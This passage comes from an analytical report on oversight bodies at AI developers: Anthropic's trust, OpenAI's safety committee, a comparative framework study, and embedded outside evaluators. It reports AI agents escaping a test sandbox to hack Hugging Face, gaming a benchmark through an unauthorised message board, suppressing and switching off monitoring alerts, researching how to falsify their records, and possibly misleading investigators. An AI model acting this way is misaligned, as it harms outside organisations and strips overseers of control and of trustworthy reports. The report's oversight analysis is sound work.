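The trust can also demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and has the right to approve the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers on 29 April (Anthropic, 2026). Neither the reviewing organisation nor anyone there who works on or supervises the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise criticise the report and how Anthropic treated them.

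Unless the trust requests an outside review, the policy requires one only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. A model meets this condition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI development. Less capable models get an outside review only if the trust requests one or Anthropic volunteers.

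This power partly makes up for the trust's distance from the work, because trustees who doubt an analysis can have specialists examine it. But asking for a review doesn't stop a release. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, so a model released just after one report may not appear in another for about six months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the trust can demand reviews only of Risk Reports.

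An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It does not judge whether the resulting decisions were right.

Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent. The trust's review powers therefore have weaker legal protection than those of OpenAI's committee, which are covered by the agreement with California. However, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with commentary from the trust.

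### The twelve-company study

Other developers have documented much less. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research nonprofit, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% (no mention of a measure) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). They weighted the criteria by importance and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers scored first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

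Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores for independent oversight varied much more.

| Measure | Highest scores | Remaining companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight at 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver 90%; Anthropic 25% | Nine at 10% or less |
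| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75%; Google DeepMind 10% | Ten at 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risks | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10% | Seven at 0% |

A company that copied the best commitment made by any of the twelve on each criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. This is good evidence that most companies could promise more, since a competitor has already made each of those promises.

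The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did or how well a review body works. OpenAI's board committee could score 90% whether or not it had any staff. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

The study is also a guide to what Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had put in their frameworks by 2025:

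- **Google DeepMind** referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework, without making clear whether they advise or oversee.
- **Microsoft** had a Chief Responsible AI Officer with unclear duties, and gave named senior executives responsibility for managing risks. It also made its framework subject to independent internal audit, but did not specify whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff had followed procedures.
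- **Meta** mentioned a leadership team and said it would consult outside experts where relevant. It documented no independent review body.
- **xAI** promised to review regularly whether it was following its framework, but documented no independent body to do so.

In the table below, "not documented" for these four companies means not documented in the frameworks in the study. The companies may have described other bodies elsewhere or created them later.

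| Body | Appointed by | Reports to | Technical staff | Access | Stop authority | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, under the older framework | OpenAI's leaders | Preparedness team, status in dispute | Reports on tests and safeguards | None | Not documented |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | None publicly known | Briefings; chair sees what the company's directors see | Can halt releases; scope before release unclear | None for its decisions |
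| Anthropic: responsible scaling officer | Not documented | Not documented | Internal experts draft the Risk Reports | Full Risk Reports | Approves decisions, with the chief executive on Risk Reports | Company publishes redacted Risk Reports |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not documented in the policy | Not documented in the policy | None documented, but can demand outside review | Risk Reports, internal criticism and briefings | Only when marginal risk is a major part of the case | None in the policy |
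| Google DeepMind: unnamed governance bodies | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Microsoft: Chief Responsible AI Officer and internal audit | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Meta: no independent body documented | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI: no independent body documented | – | – | – | – | – | – |

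### What has changed since the study

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and Anthropic's new promise to let reviewers publish criticism fills much of that gap. The trust's powers to demand a review and approve the reviewers are also new.

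The trust's position may have weakened in one respect. Under the 2025 policy, it received the decision to release a model, and the supporting report, before Anthropic released the model. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to share this information promptly after approval, but does not have to wait until the trustees have read it.

At OpenAI, the agreement with California and Christiano's appointment have strengthened the board committee, while the Safety Advisory Group's position has become less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic have also invited in outsiders. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported a similar plan at OpenAI.

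Both companies may soon also answer to public shareholders. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the 10 November 2026 launch of the roadshow for its first public share sale. OpenAI is reportedly planning its own sale for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

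## What have those bodies done when a decision was contested?

It is hard to judge a review body from its formal powers until people disagree about a decision. Two ethics boards at technology companies faced such a disagreement early on, and neither remained intact afterward.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had ever met. The case shows how quickly a company can abolish a body established only by an announcement. It is not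 evidence about the value of outside advice, because the dispute was about the council's membership.

Axon, which sells Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. A year later the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the members voted eight to four against a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Weeks later a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Members had urged him not to. Nine of the twelve resigned, and Axon paused the project.

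Axon had taken the board's advice when it probably had little to lose by doing so, and ignored it when the chief executive badly wanted something the board opposed. The resignations added to a public outcry, which achieved more than the board's vote had. But advisers who resign can't do so again over a later decision, and the company is left with fewer internal critics.

### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

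OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had the Deployment Safety Board, a body closer to the work. According to Microsoft, the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. They used the process on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Former insiders have since described attempts to bypass the board.

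The first dispute is over whether the joint board had approved certain features of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey of Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. It reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar version from The New Yorker, in which Toner asked for the documents and found no approval for the most controversial features. Both versions may rest on the same people's memories, so they are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

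In the second dispute, according to Windows Central's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. An independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam Online identifies the director as Tasha McCauley and quotes Jacob Hilton, a researcher, who said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

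Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the test did not involve GPT-4 but later confirmed that it did, so the test is the best established part of either story. It is less clear what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leaders did not know of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership.

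A third account comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and accused of abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026, the court heard a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

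Murati's testimony is better evidence than the earlier accounts because she was describing her own conversation and faced penalties for lying. But it did not cover the three features or the test in India, so it makes those stories more plausible without confirming either. Murati now runs a competing company, but The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, which makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy.

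Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony warrants more caution. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

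The trial did not settle who was right about the safety board, because Musk's claims were about money and the company's mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

If the accounts of the features and of Murati's conversation are accurate, the joint board's reviewers may have done their job well. The problem arose afterwards, when other people learned what the board had decided, or whether it needed to decide, from an executive who wanted the model released. Toner discovered the discrepancy by asking for the paperwork. A simple precaution would be for reviewers to send each decision directly to the directors.

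### What people who work with review boards say

Most companies' review boards never appear in court cases or news reports. Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). The interviewees worked with AI or data science at companies, universities, charities and government bodies. The researchers chose technical staff over executives because they wanted people who had been through the reviews. Eight of the 17 worked somewhere with a board that reviewed algorithms.

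| Sector | Boards | Boards that could refuse approval | How those boards decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 3 | Majority vote, unanimous vote, or decision by the co-chairs |
| Finance | 2 | 2 | Consensus |
| Government | 1 | 0 | – |
| Technology | 1 | 0 | – |

The finance boards and some health boards examined every algorithm and spent more effort on the riskier ones. One finance interviewee said approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model and take two weeks to a month for a complex one. In one health organisation, approval could take more than a year. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee had trouble getting reviews on time from people whose main job was something else.

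Ten interviewees credited success to fitting the board into the organisation's existing controls, making this the most common explanation. Six mentioned support from leaders, and some of them thought it mattered most. Thirteen named the tension with profit as an obstacle, far more than named any other. Some feared that managers would cut review staff in a downturn, and one explained that such staff are often among the first to go because ordinary performance measures do not count the failures they prevent.

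Almost none of the interviewees could say how to tell whether a board worked. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one interviewee in finance pointed to the lack of public failures, though an ineffective board could also avoid those by luck. Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they base this on opinions, some of them from people they met at a conference on fairness and accountability, who may be inclined to favor boards. The researchers did not test whether any board had caught a dangerous system.

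Banks were already reviewing their financial models under existing rules, so a board for algorithms could join those procedures and deal with managers who were used to having proposals rejected. A young AI company has to build such procedures and habits while racing its competitors. But the study included only one technology board, so it cannot show that the sector's boards are generally weak.

### OpenAI's committee and the events of 2026

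Unlike the technology board in the study, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to refuse. Its chair, Zico Kolter, described this power to O'Brien as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether the committee had ever used it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter, especially if the committee could hire staff. But he said that the state's new agreements with OpenAI might "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew.

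The only change clearly traceable to the committee is its own independence from management, which it recommended in 2024. That change concerned the company's structure, and no product release was waiting on it.

The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

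The committee's clearest power is over releases, and it did not apply because no release was under consideration. To prevent the attack, its members would have had to learn how OpenAI isolated its test systems, doubt that the isolation would hold against these models, and object before the test began. A part-time committee that relies on company briefings was unlikely to do that, since the company's own staff took a week to recognise what had happened. The incident is better evidence about the limits of the committee's remit than about its members' courage. An oversight body that doesn't look closely at a model until its release is proposed will miss accidents that happen in the laboratory.

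Afterwards, in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September it temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. It persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

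Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product. Withdrawing it then is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a release for safety. Neither that report nor the one by CBS News mentions the committee, so they provide no evidence about it.

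The committee may have pressed in private for the model to be dropped, or managers may have dropped it before anyone had to object. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. If managers made the decision alone, nobody knows what will happen when they want to release a model and the committee does not. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing which of its pauses the committee asked for, without revealing technical secrets.

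The committee's newest member, Christiano (2026), wrote on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices in particular, and that the other committee members took the problem seriously. He also wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not meet that standard while its decisions stay confidential.

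### Three dismissals and a letter

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

They took their dispute to the review bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council. The letter presents one side. It does not set out the company's reasons, which a reader can infer only from the accusations that the researchers answer:

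- **A leak to the press.** The Information, a technology news site, had reported on supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. All three deny being the source, and say that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.
- **Contact with outsiders.** Korbak says that he followed the company's policies for dealing with outside investigators as they stood, at a time when OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni says that he discussed his work with other companies with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
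- **An executive's email.** Wang says that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and says that she reported it to the executive within minutes.
- **A memo to the board.** The researchers had heard rumours that they had shared one. They say that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

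A review body with access to the company's files could probably establish most of the facts within days, without relying on either side's account. Wang's requests to the IT department should have left records, and the directors know whether Balesni consulted them.

The committee's right to do so is less certain, because the contract that defines its powers is unpublished. Dismissing the people who investigate safety incidents might count as a safety matter, or the company might treat it as an ordinary personnel decision.

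The dismissals could hurt the committee even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because its part-time directors depend on employees to tell them what briefings leave out. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, because conduct that seemed normal one month was a reason for dismissal the next. The three had just lost their jobs, so they are not the best judges of how the remaining employees feel. At Millstone, the American nuclear regulator took this kind of fear so seriously that it made the owner pay for outside overseers to check whether employees could raise concerns safely. OpenAI's employees have no equivalent oversight.

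The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor. Researchers now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and the letter says this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI later announced an agreement with outside firms in November, so the first request has fared better than the researchers feared.

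### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. A year earlier he had made the agreement that protects the safety committee's powers. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, claims that no court has yet tested. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

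In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had been escaping from the test environment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about such incidents. Bonta had served the company with a subpoena in September.

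OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

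If OpenAI's agents had already been getting out of the test environment, as Bonta alleges, somebody should have stopped the tests until the environment was secure. OpenAI could hardly have planned for the previously unknown software flaw that it says its agents used to get into Hugging Face, but it did not need to know about that flaw to foresee an escape. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models, so the problem is not OpenAI's alone, but other companies' failures would not excuse ignoring earlier escapes.

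The figure of 80 also needs careful interpretation, because a list of incidents can mix serious attacks with minor lapses, and a company that looks hard for misbehaviour will find more of it. OpenAI itself reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and Bonta cites this in his suit. A company whose disclosures are used against it may disclose less next time, which is a drawback of enforcing safety through the courts.

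The most important question about the safety committee is how many of the alleged incidents its members heard about, and when. If they heard of few, the company was failing to inform them. If they heard of most and the testing continued, either they did not see the danger or managers did not act on their objections. News reports of the suit do not include this information, but the court could compel the company to hand over documents, which may reveal more about the committee's work than its chair has been willing to disclose.

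### Anthropic's incidents and its trust

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. It said that three organisations were affected and that the first break-in happened in April. Two weeks after the disclosure, on 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* examined. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but the recent incidents had made it less certain.

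The report also disclosed a failure that earlier reviews had missed. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached the people responsible for reviewing it.

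To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations.

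Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, did not address the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anyone who checked the report by examining only the risks it listed would have missed this one too. Anthropic has since corrected February's rating, also from "very low" to "low", and deserves credit for saying so publicly. It also warned that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely to exist.

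In a related incident, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological filters running. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

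Anthropic also gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal documents, messages and code, and had it check the draft report for omissions. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section on misalignment as candid and largely faithful but criticised it on three points: part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

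Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it released the report without doing so. Reviewers, human or software, often get this response when they see a document just before publication. A model that Anthropic trained is also a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, because it may share the blind spots of the models it is assessing. Still, this model had wider access than most outsiders get, and used it to find things the report had left out.

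The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review by humans, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not used this power. The trustees had held the power for less than four months by then, so this is weak evidence of how they will use it. But Anthropic's August report gave them good reasons to start, because it corrected an earlier report, disclosed a failure that had lasted eleven months and left out an incident identified as important in the company's own review. An outside reviewer could have examined that incident without Anthropic having to make it public.

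## Can outside evaluators working inside an AI developer supply independence?

Anthropic's trust had not called in outside reviewers by August 2026, but OpenAI had already brought in three outsiders to read files and examine what its agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They were an early and very temporary example of embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but assess safety from inside an AI developer, with access to its internal systems.

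Having outside evaluators work inside an AI developer is an attempt to escape the dilemma that Vaughan described at NASA. Evaluators inside the company can learn things that a distant reviewer would miss, and they have less to fear from its managers because the company doesn't pay their salaries. How much they keep of either advantage depends on the terms the company sets.

### Six days at OpenAI

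*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) set out to answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, whether they had worked together and whether they had hidden anything. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged them to misbehave. The agreement did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had run its own inquiry, so the investigators were studying the agents rather than OpenAI.

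It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. Only days earlier, METR had proposed that investigations of serious incidents should cover this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and the contents of an unauthorised message board where agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine of OpenAI's researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that the investigators could not question, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either.

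OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This method was likely to miss agents that had used the board for something else. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. They already had some of these. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

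This was a real check on what the company had handed over. The extra visits also let the evaluators correct a mistake of their own. They had thought that PHASEONE, a term that kept appearing on the board, was a project stage, but it was an agent's name.

Their account of the agents' motives was surprising. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program using one particular flaw, but its creators estimate that this is impossible in 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found the message board. Within hours they could work out the correct answer to any task. OpenAI was not using an automatic grader to read their transcripts, but the agents believed that one would do so and disqualify them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how this supposed grader worked.

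Nobody could have read all the evidence in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). If the average was 3 million tokens, the set contained nearly 3 billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would need about a century to read it. So the investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading, with free access worth about $400,000.

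Sol was a poor assistant. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and another time an AI agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

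Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. This is an extreme case of the problem of shared assumptions, because the investigators' assistant was the same model as some of the agents they were investigating. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their judgements about why the agents acted, since a person can check a count against a sample.

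METR took no payment, as is its policy. But OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text mentions it. The investigators stood by their conclusions, though they admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The admission was candid, but it also shows how soon reviewers begin to consider the company's reaction.

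The report on OpenAI's agents was independent in some respects. The investigators tested the company's data and published details that OpenAI had little reason to advertise, such as its agents' research into falsifying their own records. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the same people again. That claim is too strong, but the reader was right that a company's goodwill is a poor basis for the next investigation.

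The report also does not verify OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside investigators' assessment informed its analysis, but they did not see the document before OpenAI published it, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's account covers the full period from before the attack to the days after it.

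### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI developers bring outside evaluators into their offices permanently. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes him as calling this "employee-like access".

Neither promise settled what the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more flexible shortly before it reached a deal. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and the limits of their access.

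Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

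Excluding model design could matter a great deal because a new design might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. METR might notice this in tests but would have trouble establishing the cause.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The British nuclear rule on rejected advice similarly lets a company overrule its reviewers but not conceal that it has done so. However, the British company has to explain its decision to a regulator, while Anthropic has to explain itself only to its readers.

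METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

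By the IEEE's scheme for software checkers, METR's position at Anthropic resembles the integrated form. (The IEEE's "embedded" form is the weakest of the five, so the AI industry's choice of word is unfortunate.)

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November and linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it and other AI companies had agreed to independent assessments. It signed agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the announcements at length.

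Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during use inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts would be very little evidence if OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind them.

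METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR can test saved versions of the model and choose its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators would ideally have as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

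Transluce, a research lab, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than a reviewer, although it will also publish some findings. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

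The table sets these terms beside those of the earlier investigation. A dash marks a term that the news accounts leave out.

| Evaluator | Access | Staff interviews | Publication | Duration | Funding | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything not public | Six days | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
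| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with three exclusions | Staff may talk as they would to colleagues | No veto; METR may contest redactions | – | METR's policy is to take no fee; Anthropic supplies laptops and offices | Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of the Risk Report | – | Needs Anthropic's approval | – | – | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Approved contacts; others with OpenAI's knowledge | Two reports, after redaction | Four months | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI |
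| METR at OpenAI | One training run | – | After redaction | – | METR's policy is to take no fee | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Approved researchers | Nothing public on models used only internally | Six weeks, with eight more planned for 2027 | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | – | Some findings | – | – | OpenAI |

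OpenAI's most unusual rule restricts how Apollo can gather and use information from employees. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team ignored several alerts about a model. If she is not on the list of approved contacts, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Even if she is on the list, Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

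The rule is defensible because an engineer can be mistaken, and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company. Apollo's right to report a refusal is also valuable. But an employee who knows that her remark will go back to her managers for confirmation may decide not to make it, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about sharing information with outsiders. Unlike Millstone's overseers, OpenAI's evaluators are not responsible for checking whether employees feel free to speak, and the rule might make employees more afraid to.

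### How serious are the objections?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. She values interviews because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop. He has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support him, because someone who can speak only to approved colleagues about one training run does not have an employee's access.

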